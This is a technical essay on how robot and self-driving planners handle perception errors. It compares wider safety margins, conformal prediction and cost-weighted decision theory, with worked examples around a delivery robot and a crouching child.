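An efficient path can also turn an error into a collision without any selection. The shortest way around an obstacle touches the edge of the zone that the planner must avoid, because any path farther out is longer. If the rule is to keep 10 centimetres away, the robot passes at an estimated 10 centimetres. The error is harmless if the obstacle is farther away than estimated, but it reduces or eliminates the gap if the obstacle is closer.

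Suppose the delivery robot's straight path would pass the crouching child with an estimated 10 centimetres to spare. If the error in the child's sideways position is normally distributed, the chance that there is no gap at all is as follows:

| Estimated gap | Error of 10 cm (standard deviation) | Error of 20 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 16% | 31% |
| 30 cm | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 50 cm | under 0.0001% | 0.6% |

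To pass at 50 centimetres, the robot could move 40 centimetres sideways over the five metres before the child and back again over the five metres after. This adds about 3 centimetres to the path and, at 4 miles per hour, less than 0.02 seconds to the trip. A planner that minimises only distance and time will still save the 0.02 seconds. One that includes collision risk in its cost function would take the wider path at almost any sensible weight, provided that its risk estimate allows for the position error. (The smallest figure in the table isn't realistic. Actual position errors have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and children move.)

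Slack can be time as well as distance. The car in the earlier example needed about 33 metres to stop from 40 mph. If the planner chooses the highest speed at which the car can stop within its sensor range, and that speed is 40 mph, a detection half a second late means the car travels another 9 metres before braking and reaches the obstacle at about 21 mph. At a lower speed, the car might still have stopped in time.

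### Seeing the world from untested viewpoints

Engineers measure a perception system's errors on data gathered by driving or flying in a particular way. A planner that moves the robot differently will give the system different images, so the measured error rate may no longer apply. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) calls this problem closed-loop distribution shift and proposes a way to set margins that guard against it.

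Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone whose engineers train its vision model on daytime images and then use it at night. A planner can cause a similar mismatch between training and use even if the surroundings stay the same. If the engineers gather their images on slow, cautious flights, and the planner later flies faster because those flights went well, the camera may supply more blurred images than the model learned from.

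A robot's path also determines how much it can see. Suppose the wall beside the delivery robot ends at a driveway, where a child is standing one metre past the corner and one metre back from the line of the wall. If the robot travels half a metre from the wall, it can first see the child when it is half a metre short of the corner. At 4 miles per hour, that is about 0.8 seconds before it draws level with the child. If it travels two metres from the wall, it can see the child from two metres short of the corner, which gives it about 1.7 seconds. Even with equally good perception software, staying close to the wall halves the time available to detect the child.

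Self-driving research offers plenty of indirect evidence. Open-loop and closed-loop tests often rank systems differently, partly because only closed-loop tests score a system on situations it creates itself (*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). *LaWanle* (2026) notes that a system trained to imitate human drivers compounds its errors once it leaves the states those drivers visited.

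But the gap between the two kinds of test has other causes. Open-loop tests penalise sensible driving that differs from the recording, and the other cars in them don't react. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within a single family of models, but not across different designs.

Bakshi and Bose measured the shift more directly, again for learned scores. In all but one of the cases where hard search did damage, the scorer ranked plans less accurately in the states the search reached than in those the original policy reached. New viewpoints make errors more likely but don't guarantee them. On the window task, most states lay outside the training data even without search, and searching still helped.

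### Searching for perception errors that cause crashes

Two groups have tested how small a perception error can be and still make a planner crash. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at the British company Five AI tested two planners in five simulated driving scenarios (*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, 2023). They first tuned the system until 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors caused no collision in any scenario. To find errors that did, their program deleted one vehicle at a time from the planner's input and found the shortest gap in detection that still led to a crash. It then restored as many detections as it could and added small position errors, keeping only changes that raised the standard perception score and still ended in a crash.

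Most of the resulting errors scored above the 99th percentile of the detector's own results on real recordings. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection out of 390, along with position errors averaging 6 centimetres, caused a crash even though the perception score was 0.98 out of 1. When the car was only following another car, the crash with the highest perception score involved 148 missed detections out of 475. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that car-following tolerates more errors because the car only has to adapt its speed.

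In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to imitate the errors of three camera-based detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives. They then searched the plausible errors for ones that made a planned path hit something within three seconds. For one detector, the share of scenes with a planned collision rose from 3.36% with the most likely errors to 6.20% with the worst plausible ones. A much narrower search, within one standard deviation of the typical error, raised it to 4.47%. The harmful errors were no larger than those the detectors made. They mostly caused sudden braking or acceleration, sometimes in stationary traffic.

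Both studies show that a vehicle with a high perception score can still crash. They provide less evidence about efficiency, because the researchers' programs did the searching, not the planners, and neither group compared an efficient planner with one that kept more room. Hanselmann and colleagues' planner was a network that imitated human drivers and did not minimise a cost function while driving. In both studies, the other vehicles followed fixed paths.

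The harmful errors may also be rare. Most of the crashes disappeared when Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to these errors, which is consistent with the earlier finding that 100 random samples caused no crashes. But 100 samples can't rule out a crash that happens once in ten thousand, and the group says it could not calculate the total probability of such errors.

### Errors that change nothing

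Most perception errors probably do no harm, because the robot would have done the same thing anyway. If the best path costs 10 and the next best 14, any error that changes the difference by less than 4 leaves the choice as it was. A box across the street can be a child, a dog or a trash bag without affecting the delivery robot's path at all. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) turns this into a method, adding hypothetical objects to the planner's input to find the places where an object would change its decision. Its closed-loop test, on 155 simulated routes with three versions of the traffic on each, counts the times a car failed to brake when it had to and the times it braked hard unnecessarily. (Scoring perception by its effect on the planner is part of the case for weighing each possibility by its cost.)

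Averaging repeated readings reduces other errors. If 25 position readings each have an independent error of 10 centimetres, their average has an error of 2 centimetres. But errors in successive images are seldom independent, as Sinha and colleagues stress. If the errors in any two readings have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 25 still has an error of about 7 centimetres, and more readings barely reduce it. The wrong labels in the Lyft recordings were persistent errors of this kind.

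Feedback can't always make up for perception errors, as Yan and colleagues show in simulation. They tested four controllers that kept a car five metres behind another. The car ahead went undetected for a quarter of a second at a time on average. When it was undetected about 11% of the time and drove at a constant speed, all four controllers held the distance. When it was undetected about 43% of the time and its speed varied, three controllers failed to hold the distance, with collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds. The fourth, which Yan and colleagues had designed to handle these errors, stayed safe.

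Frequent replanning also creates more opportunities for the optimizer's curse, because a planner that chooses again at every step can fail by reaching just one state where its estimates are badly wrong. Bakshi and Bose found that hard search usually gained more on average than their cautious rule but lost far more in its worst state.

A planner can also optimise for safety if its cost function includes uncertainty. *RAP* (2022), short for risk-aware prediction, tested a planner that chose a robot's acceleration near a pedestrian by sampling the ways the pedestrian might walk. With few samples, a conventional risk-sensitive planner underestimated the chance of a collision and kept too closely to its intended speed. *RAP* instead biased the predictions toward the dangerous possibilities before planning. Over 500 simulated episodes, this kept the robot clear of near-collisions even with few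 samples.

But the uncertainty is also an estimate, and the planner can just as easily favour paths where it is too low. One common way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks and see how much they disagree. Bakshi and Bose found that this understated the spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because networks trained on the same labels make the same mistakes. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement restored the drawer task to 10 successes out of 10 with one set of labels, but led to only 1 out of 10 with another.

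### When to expect amplification

A planner that seeks efficiency is most likely to make perception errors worse when many paths have similar true costs and the errors in their estimates differ from path to path. The risk is also high when the cost function doesn't reward clearance beyond a fixed minimum that is about the size of a typical error. Changing how the robot moves without retesting its perception adds to the risk. A crowded sidewalk with several ways through, or a turn across traffic, fits this description better than an empty path or steadily following another car.

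Planning should amplify perception errors only slightly when one action is clearly best, when the robot has time to look again before it commits, or when the planner accounts for collision risk using well-calibrated probabilities. An engineer could check for amplification by simulating both the paths a planner chose and the ones it rejected. If the estimates were too optimistic more often for the chosen paths than for the rejected ones, the planner is selecting errors rather than just passing them on.

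A perception error can still be fatal when the planner only passes it on, which is mostly what happened in Tempe. While there was still time to stop, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path, so a planner that put no weight on speed would have had no more reason to brake for her. The planner chose a path because of the error only when it briefly planned to steer right.

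## The case for wider safety margins when perception is uncertain

In the earlier example, the delivery robot could give a crouching child 40 centimetres more room with a delay of less than 0.02 seconds. The case for wider margins starts from trade-offs like this one, where a small delay could prevent an irreversible injury. On this view, uncertainty should constrain the planner. The less certain the estimate of what is nearby, the fewer movements the planner may use, and it searches for an efficient path only among those.

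A cost function instead weighs risk against delay, so a large enough time saving can always justify the risk. Suppose the designers count hitting a child as equal to 100,000 seconds of delay, a little over a day. The planner will then accept a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting the child to save five seconds. If 1,000 robots each made that choice 20 times a day, they would hit about one child a day. If the designers gave hitting a child more weight, a larger time saving would still justify the same risk. A rule that the risk must stay below one in a million would rule out the close pass however much time it saved.

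Delay also gives the robot time to take more sensor readings, so a margin that is wide ten metres from an obstacle can often shrink before it restricts the robot's movement. It is still hard to decide how wide the margin should be at first.

### A limit on the probability of collision

Under a chance constraint, the planner rejects any plan whose probability of collision exceeds a set limit ε:

$$P(\text{no collision at any point in the plan}) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

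To check this quickly, planners often convert the probability into a distance. *A Real-Time Approach for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamic Obstacles* (2020) does so by assuming that the errors in the robot's position *p* and the obstacle's position *q* are normally distributed. In at least one direction, the estimated positions must then satisfy

$$|\hat p-\hat q| \;\ge\; d + z\sqrt{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2}$$

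Here *d* is the distance that would be enough if both positions were exact, the σs are the standard deviations of the two errors, and *z* is larger when the permitted risk is smaller. The planner divides the total permitted risk among the obstacles and time steps.

If the delivery robot's own position has an error of 5 centimetres and the child's has an error of 10, limiting the risk at a single moment to 1% requires 26 centimetres of extra distance. Dividing the same 1% among five obstacles and 20 time steps leaves 0.01% for each obstacle at each step, which increases the extra distance to 42 centimetres. Doubling both errors then doubles the extra distance to 83 centimetres.

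The margin therefore widens with the stated uncertainty, but that uncertainty may be wrong. When the probabilities come from a prediction model, the guarantee applies only to the model's estimates, as *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) acknowledges. An overconfident classifier like the one in the Lyft data could pass the test easily even if the real risk were far above the limit.

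### An action that is safe in every possible state

Another approach does without probabilities and uses the largest error that perception could have made. It builds on control barrier functions. A barrier function *h* is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For the delivery robot, *h* could simply be the gap to the child. The simplest form of the rule limits how fast *h* may fall:

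$$\dot h \ge -k\,h$$

With *k* = 1 per second, a robot two metres from the child may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to 0.5. The robot has to keep slowing down as it approaches, so it never reaches the child.

This works only if the robot's software has the true value of *h*. Near the edge of safety, a moderate error can make an unsafe state look safe, as Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, explain. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore require a command *u* that is safe for every state *x* consistent with the measurement *y*:

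$$\sup_{u}\;\inf_{x\in X(y)}\;\big[\dot h(x,u)+k\,h(x)\big]\ge 0$$

In words, the controller looks for the command whose worst case is best and checks that *h* does not fall too fast even then. Checking every possible state is difficult, so they replace this test with a stricter one that needs only the estimated state $\hat x$:

$$\dot h(\hat x,u)-\epsilon(y)\,\big(L_1+L_2\lVert u\rVert\big)\;\ge\;-k\,h(\hat x)$$

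The largest possible error is ε(*y*), and the constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ reflect how sharply the terms of the rule can change between nearby states. Because the penalty grows with the size of the command, a large error can rule out forceful movements while still allowing gentle ones.

For the delivery robot, the formula reduces to a speed limit of *k* times the difference between the estimated gap and the largest error. If the gap could be 20 centimetres smaller than it appears, the limit at an estimated gap of one metre falls from 1 to 0.8 metres per second. When the estimated gap is less than 20 centimetres, the robot must back away.

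Dean and colleagues tried the method on a simulated Segway, using a model trained on 800 camera images to estimate its position and tilt. From the same starting state, the Segway left its safe range under the ordinary rule but stayed inside it under the robust rule.

The method needs a limit on the error in every state, though, and machine-learning research usually measures the average error. If the limit is large, there may be no command that satisfies the constraint. Dean and colleagues say that designers often add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the constraint but penalizes it heavily for doing so. The robot then always has a command it can carry out, but the constraint is once again a penalty to be weighed against other goals.

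### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors, whatever their distribution. Suppose engineers test the delivery robot's perception in nine places. In each, they measure how far a real obstacle extends beyond the outline the software drew around it.

1. Collect the errors. In centimetres, they are 12, 4, 26, 9, 41, 7, 18, 6 and 15.
2. Rank them: 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 26, 41.
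3. Take the quantile. To cover a share 1 − ε of future cases using *n* past ones, multiply (*n* + 1) by (1 − ε), round up, and take the error with that rank. For 80% coverage, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 26 centimetres.
4. Enlarge the obstacles. The software extends every outline by 26 centimetres on all sides, and the planner stays outside the enlarged outlines.

The formula uses *n* + 1 to include the next place. If that place is no different in kind from the first nine, its error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being within the margin. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that the ten errors were equally likely to come in any order.

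Higher coverage requires more data. For 90% coverage, the margin is the largest of the nine errors, 41 centimetres. For 95%, it would be the tenth-smallest error, but there are only nine, so the formula gives no finite margin until the engineers have tested at least 19 places. For 99.9%, they need to test at least 999.

The promised 80% is also an average over all the sets of nine places the engineers might have picked. Some sets would consist mostly of easy places, and about one set in 20 would produce a margin that covers less than 57% of future cases.

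### Calibrating on whole rooms

A robot that crosses a room takes many images of the same furniture, so the errors in those images are not separate tests. The images also come from particular viewpoints, and a different planner would visit others (the closed-loop distribution shift described earlier). *Perceive With Confidence*, by a group at Princeton University, deals with both problems by counting each room as one test and scoring it by its worst viewpoint. The score of room *i* is

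$$U_i=\min\{\,q : A_i\subseteq B_{s,i}+\Delta_q \ \text{ for every viewpoint } s\,\}$$

where $A_i$ is the space that the visible chairs really occupy, $B_{s,i}$ is the set of boxes that the detector draws from viewpoint *s*, and $\Delta_q$ enlarges each box by *q* on every side. A visible chair that the detector misses entirely counts as an error too, and some other box has to grow until it covers that chair.

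The group generated 400 simulated rooms, each eight metres square with one to five chairs, and used a fixed set of 2,000 robot positions. It aimed for no missed detections in 85% of new rooms. To guard against an unlucky set of calibration rooms, it chose a margin that would meet this target with 99% probability. This meant using roughly the 357th of the 400 ranked scores instead of the 341st.

 

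The resulting margin was 75 centimetres. Calibrating on the average viewpoint instead of the worst gave 5 centimetres.

Scoring by the worst viewpoint also protects against a planner that tends to choose paths whose risk the software has underestimated. In a room where the margin is wide enough, the enlarged boxes cover the visible chairs from every tested position, so it doesn't matter which path the planner chooses.

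The 75-centimetre margin around each chair shrinks as the robot moves, whereas a permanent margin of that size would block many rooms. The software keeps a spot marked as occupied only while it has fallen inside an enlarged box in every view so far. The planner also rules out any movement that would make a later collision unavoidable.

In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot never hit a chair, although it reached its goal slightly less often than with the other methods. With the average-viewpoint margin, it collided in 14% of rooms. The group also tried splitting 400 rooms between retraining the detector and calibration. With 200 rooms for each, the margin was 64 centimetres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of the test rooms. With 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 93 centimetres and the success rate fell to 76%. The robot had no collisions with either split.

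The group then sent a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot through 30 real arrangements of four to eight chairs, using a 73-centimetre margin taken from the simulation. The robot stayed safe in 27 of the 30 trials, or 90%. With the average-viewpoint margin, now 2 centimetres, the software missed part of a chair in every trial and the robot hit a chair in half of them. Path lengths were similar with both margins. The 90% result is consistent with the guaranteed 85% safety rate, but a system that was safe only 80% of the time would do at least as well in about one in eight experiments of this size. The test was also limited to stationary chairs, and an 85% safety target would be far too low around children.

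### More missed chairs but fewer collisions

One of the group's simulations complicates the argument that seeking efficiency makes perception errors worse. When the goal is out of sight, the planner heads for an intermediate point, which it chooses by adding a penalty for the route there to the distance that would remain. The group compared the usual equal weights with a version that gave the remaining distance ten times the weight.

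| Margin based on | Weight on remaining distance | Rooms with a missed detection | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average viewpoint | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average viewpoint | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst viewpoint | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst viewpoint | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The robot moved to positions less like those in the calibration set when the weight was heavier, and with the average-viewpoint margin it missed chairs in more rooms but hit far fewer chairs. The test counts a missed detection if the software ever marks part of a chair as free space, even if the robot never goes near it. The robot may have hit fewer chairs because its new routes crossed fewer of these wrongly marked places. With 100 rooms per setting, the fall in collisions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in missed detections could be.

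Equal weights minimise the estimated length of the whole trip, while a weight of ten draws the robot towards points near the goal even if they take longer to reach, so the heavier weight is not simply "more efficient". A planner's effect on perception errors can therefore differ from its effect on collisions, and both depend on what it minimises. The worst-viewpoint margin prevented collisions under either setting.

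### Margins for uncertain labels

The chair experiments concern the location of objects, but the delivery robot also has to allow for their type. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a wheeled robot that had to stay 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and half a metre from trees. Its software divides the map into cells and gives each cell a probability for every type of object. It keeps every type whose probability reaches a threshold, not just the most likely one, and the robot stays at the largest distance that any of them requires.

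The threshold comes from 50 calibration environments, each scored by the lowest probability that the software gave to a true label along ten paths. Overconfidence in wrong labels therefore lowers the threshold, because it leaves the true labels with low probabilities. If true labels have often scored as little as 3%, an object rated "97% box, 3% child" still counts as a possible child.

The researchers compared three planners in 61 new environments, with a target of 90%:

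| Labels the planner uses | All true labels included | Mission success | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label only | 10% | 66% | 49 m |
| Set based on the software's own probabilities | 42% | 77% | 66 m |
| Set based on conformal prediction | 90% | 97% | 72 m |

Most failures of the first two planners involved partly hidden objects. In one case, a person stood behind trees and the most likely label was "tree". The conformal set also included "person", so the robot kept its distance. Using the uncalibrated probabilities accounted for about three-quarters of the extra distance but only about a third of the extra success. When the margins left no path to the goal, the calibrated robot moved to view ambiguous cells from new positions until it could rule out some of their labels.

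A fixed safety margin can be too wide in some places and too narrow in others. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to set the margin from features such as the width of a passage, then calibrated its output. They simulated faults such as glass that the lidar missed and obstacles hidden from view. The success rate was 87.8% with a fixed conformal margin and 91.5% with the variable one, and paths were 12.2% longer with the fixed margin but only 4.5% longer with the variable one. The fixed margin kept the robot farther from obstacles, with a minimum clearance of about 35 centimetres against 29, so extra room helped most when the planner added it where it was needed.

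### Margins for things that move

Forecasts of moving obstacles usually get worse the further ahead they look. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, calculate a separate margin for each future time step and prove a limit on the total risk:

$$P(\text{unsafe at some step})\;\le\;\sum_t (1-c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the coverage at step *t*. Twenty steps with 95% coverage each give a limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the total below 1% takes 99.95% coverage at each step, and therefore at least 1,999 recorded cases.

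Margins of this kind might have made Uber's car brake in Tempe. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was, but she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second, so the prediction was off by almost 5 metres at impact. A margin that covered such errors would have extended into the car's lane. But a car that kept the same margin around every apparently stationary object could hardly drive down a city street.

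People also react to robots, for example by stopping or stepping aside, so errors recorded around one style of driving may not apply to another. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) handles this by alternating between planning the robot's path and recalibrating the forecasts of people's movements given that path. The method was tested only in simulation.

In a crowd, the margins may leave no path. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) first lets the planner treat the margins as penalties, then checks the proposed path against the full margins. If the path fails, the software checks alternatives such as waiting, slowing down or turning while braking. If they all fail, the robot brakes and the software records that no certified action existed. In the long run, the share of time the robot spends too close to people cannot exceed the chosen error rate plus the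 share of time when it has lost track of somebody or has no certified action.

In simulated crowds of 4 to 12 people, this robot reached its goal in at least 80% of trials in every setting and collided in at most 10%, though each setting had only ten trials. A planner that treated its margins as hard constraints rarely collided but often ran out of time, which is a form of the freezing that critics of caution emphasise.

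### When conditions differ from the calibration data

The main objection to conformal margins is that they are reliable only if new cases resemble those used for calibration, so a margin calibrated on chairs is not guaranteed to work for children. Some guarantees also don't cover objects that the sensors never register. Sundarsingh and colleagues assume that every occupied cell in view returns a measurement, and Guo and colleagues count untracked people separately.

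One reply is to keep adjusting the margin while the robot is working. A basic update rule for a margin *q* is

$$q \leftarrow q+\gamma\,(m-\alpha)$$

where *m* is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not, α is the target error rate, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 10 centimetres, each miss widens the margin by 9 centimetres and each success narrows it by 1. The margin holds steady on average only when one forecast in ten misses. This doesn't require exchangeability, but it controls only the long-run average, and the margin widens only after a miss.

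Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, trained robots in simulated crowds of 20 people and then made the people cross the robot's route, merge into its path or speed up. An existing method with adaptive circular margins was meant to cover people's actual positions 90% of the time, but its coverage averaged 73–85% in the crossing and merging crowds. Collisions rose from 2.7% of runs in familiar crowds to 20–30% across the three changes. Li and colleagues replaced the circles with ellipses that stretch in the directions where forecasts have been worst. Coverage improved to 79–88% with 60% less area, and collisions fell to 13–24%, partly because the training also changed.

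These robots had learned through penalties to stay out of the margins, and the software capped their size, so the experiment didn't test a strict constraint. An earlier method that used forecasts without calibrated margins did even worse, colliding in 35–46% of runs in the changed crowds.

Smaller changes in conditions may do less damage. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated their maps at midday with trees in fixed rows, then tested them at dusk and dawn with trees placed at random. The label sets included every true label in 80% of environments, down from 90%. Mission success fell less, from 97% to 93%, because a wrong label does not always affect the path.

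Engineers can also calibrate safety margins by what a place looks like instead of where it is. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) does this for errors in predicting a vehicle's own movement. Their software groups situations by camera view, speed and action, and calculates a separate margin for each group. A car could then allow for ice on an unfamiliar road if the calibration data included some driving on ice. The guarantee holds on average within each group, because no finite dataset can guarantee useful margins for every individual case.

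The delivery robot could similarly have a separate margin for low shapes at dusk, but dividing the data leaves fewer cases in each group. With fewer than nine recorded cases in that group, conformal prediction gives no finite margin at 90% coverage, so the robot could not pass the shape.

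## The case for weighing each possibility by its probability and cost

When safety margins leave no way past the brown shape, the delivery robot has to stop, whether the chance of a child is 30% or one in a million. Decision theory offers another approach, in which the planner compares the cost of stopping with the cost of the risk. The planner keeps every possibility that perception has not ruled out, multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability, and takes the action with the lowest total:

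$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\sum_s P(s)\,C(s,a)$$

Here *P(s)* is the probability that the world is in state *s*, and *C(s,a)* is the cost of taking action *a* in that state. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) describes planning for self-driving cars this way, except that the planner maximises utility instead of minimising cost. On this view, the robot needs no separate rule for caution. If "30% child" stays in the sum and hitting a child has a high enough cost, the robot will slow down or go around. By the same calculation, it will carry on if there is a 30% chance of a trash bag.

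### The threshold for braking

Suppose a vehicle can only brake or continue, and *p* is the probability that a person is in its path. Braking for nobody costs $C_{false}$, which covers delay, discomfort and the chance of being hit from behind. Continuing into a person costs $C_{hit}$. If the two correct decisions cost nothing, braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{false}$ and continuing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{hit}$. Braking is better when

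$$(1-p)\,C_{false} < p\,C_{hit} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false}+C_{hit}}$$

| Cost of hitting a person, as a multiple of braking for nobody | Brake if the probability of a person exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% |

Suppose the classifier gives 60% box, 25% trash bag, 12% flowerpot and 3% child. If hitting a child is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, the robot should brake whenever the probability of a child is above about 1%, so it should brake here even though "child" is the least likely label. If hitting a child were only 10 times as bad, the threshold would be about 9% and the robot should continue.

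In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule and illustrated it with credit cards. A company may be right to refuse a large purchase that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With Elkan's figures, the company should refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%. Similarly, a vehicle's threshold for braking should fall as speed rises, because a faster impact does more harm, and rise when a truck is following closely.

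Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Braking for a real person takes time, so it has a cost too. If braking costs the same amount *D* whatever is ahead, the threshold becomes $D/C_{hit}$. When hitting a person is 100 times as costly as braking, the threshold rises only from 0.99% to 1%.

### When another look is worth the delay

A robot can often slow down and take another reading before it decides. Suppose the sidewalk is too narrow for a detour, and a close pass would hit a crouching child one time in a hundred. Hitting a child counts as 100,000 seconds of delay, as in the earlier example, so passing has an expected cost of 1,000 seconds if the shape is a child and nothing if it is a box. Stopping to wait for a remote supervisor takes 30 seconds either way, so with only these two options the robot should stop if the probability of a child is above 3%.

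Now add a third option. For two seconds of delay, the robot can take another reading that is right 90% of the time, whichever the shape is. If the probability of a child is 5%, the new reading will be "child" 14% of the time, which raises the probability to 32%, so the robot should stop. The other 86% of the time it will be "box", which lowers the probability to 0.58%, so the robot can pass. The expected costs in seconds are:

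- Pass at once: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50
- Stop at once: 30
- Look again: 2 + 0.14 × 30 + 0.86 × 5.8 = 11.2

Looking once and then deciding beats both alternatives when the initial probability is between about 0.6% and 20%. Below that range, the risk is too small to justify spending two seconds on a look. Above the range, even a "box" reading would leave the probability over 3%, so the robot would stop whatever it saw.

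At the original estimate of 30%, allowing a second extra look makes looking again better than stopping at once. If the robot stops after any "child" reading and passes only after two "box" readings, the expected cost is about 19 seconds, compared with 30 for stopping at once. This assumes that errors in the two readings are independent, which is seldom true of successive images. The robot must also still have room to stop after its last look.

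Chen and colleagues use a similar calculation to decide when a car should send an uncertain scene to a larger model in the cloud. Their software simulates several versions of the scene and estimates how much the planner's cost would fall if the true version were known. It then subtracts penalties for the request and the delay, and sends the scene only if enough benefit remains and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. On a simulated 110-metre route with four unfamiliar objects, the car finished in 22.4 seconds with two requests, compared with 24.1 seconds with four requests at fixed intervals and 25.9 seconds with none.

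That benefit is mostly saved time, because the car avoids unknown objects until the larger model has identified them. The method also depends on the smaller model giving unfamiliar objects low confidence, which it did for only 61% of those in the test set. If the smaller model confidently labelled a child as a box, the larger model wouldn't check the label.

### Planning over beliefs

Planning several looks ahead is an example of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The true state is hidden, so the planner works with a belief, which gives every possible state a probability. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, sets out the two steps. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, the software updates its belief *b*:

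$$b'(s') \;\propto\; Z(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

*T* is the probability that the action changes state *s* into *s′*, and *Z* is the probability of the observation in the new state. The value of a belief is then the reward expected now plus the value of the beliefs that may follow:

$$V(b)=\max_a\Big[R(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b')\Big]$$

The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The formula has no separate term for information, so looking again is valuable only because it can lead to beliefs that allow better actions.

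Kaelbling et al. (1998) illustrate this with a problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 but indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average. Even after one sound from the left, opening the right-hand door loses 6.5 points on average, so it is better to listen again. The best long-run policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, which gives 97% confidence about where it is.

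If listening is only 65% accurate, one side must be five sounds ahead, which takes about 15 attempts on average instead of 2.7. A robot with poor sensors might similarly have to look for much longer before it could justify passing.

Exact solutions take too long to compute for most robots because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. With three actions and two possible readings at each step, there are about 60 million sequences ten steps long. A map of 100 squares, each either clear or occupied, has about 10³⁰ states. Kurniawati writes that until the early 2000s, most test problems had fewer than 30 states and the best algorithms still took hours to solve them. The breakthrough came from calculating good actions only for a sample of the beliefs the robot might reach. The first such method to handle hundreds of states solved a problem with 870 states in about 50 hours.

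Newer approximations can run while a car is driving. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which its planner evaluated more than 10,000 possible futures and responded within 14 milliseconds. To do this, the planner assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first action. It can therefore account for the value of waiting, but not for the better view one position might give over another, because it assumes that either would resolve all uncertainty. It also models uncertainty about where other road users will go, not about what they are.

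### Scoring errors by their effect on the planner

If only the planner's choice matters, engineers should judge a perception error by how it changes that choice. Li and Yang do this by calculating the expected utility of the best action minus that of an alternative, first with the true scene and then with the perceived one. An error is harmful if it reduces this advantage. Their score for an error is the largest reduction across all the alternatives.

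In the main example, a car two metres wide approaches a traffic cone whose sideways position is uncertain. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is, and driving past it has a utility of zero.

| True range of cone positions | Perceived range | Best action given the truth | True advantage | Perceived advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 m to one side of the car's centre line | 0 to 1 m to that side | Continue | 5 | −5 |
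| Up to 1.5 m either side | Up to 0.5 m either side | Brake | 1.7 | 5 |

In the first row, the error makes the car brake for a cone it would have missed. In the second, the cone actually has a two-thirds chance of being in the car's path, so continuing has an expected utility of −6.7 and braking is slightly better. The error makes a collision look certain, which strengthens the case for braking, the right action. A conventional accuracy score would penalise both errors. An error that moved the first cone to the same distance on the other side would not change the car's decision, because the car would still miss the cone.

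Li and Yang also tested the method on missed vehicles by removing a stationary vehicle from the perceived scene in front of a car that needed about 30 metres to stop. The method rated a miss at 30 metres as the worst, because the car could just have stopped if it had detected the vehicle. At 20 metres, the car would have hit the vehicle even after detecting it. Conventional scores that take distance into account rated the nearest misses as the worst.

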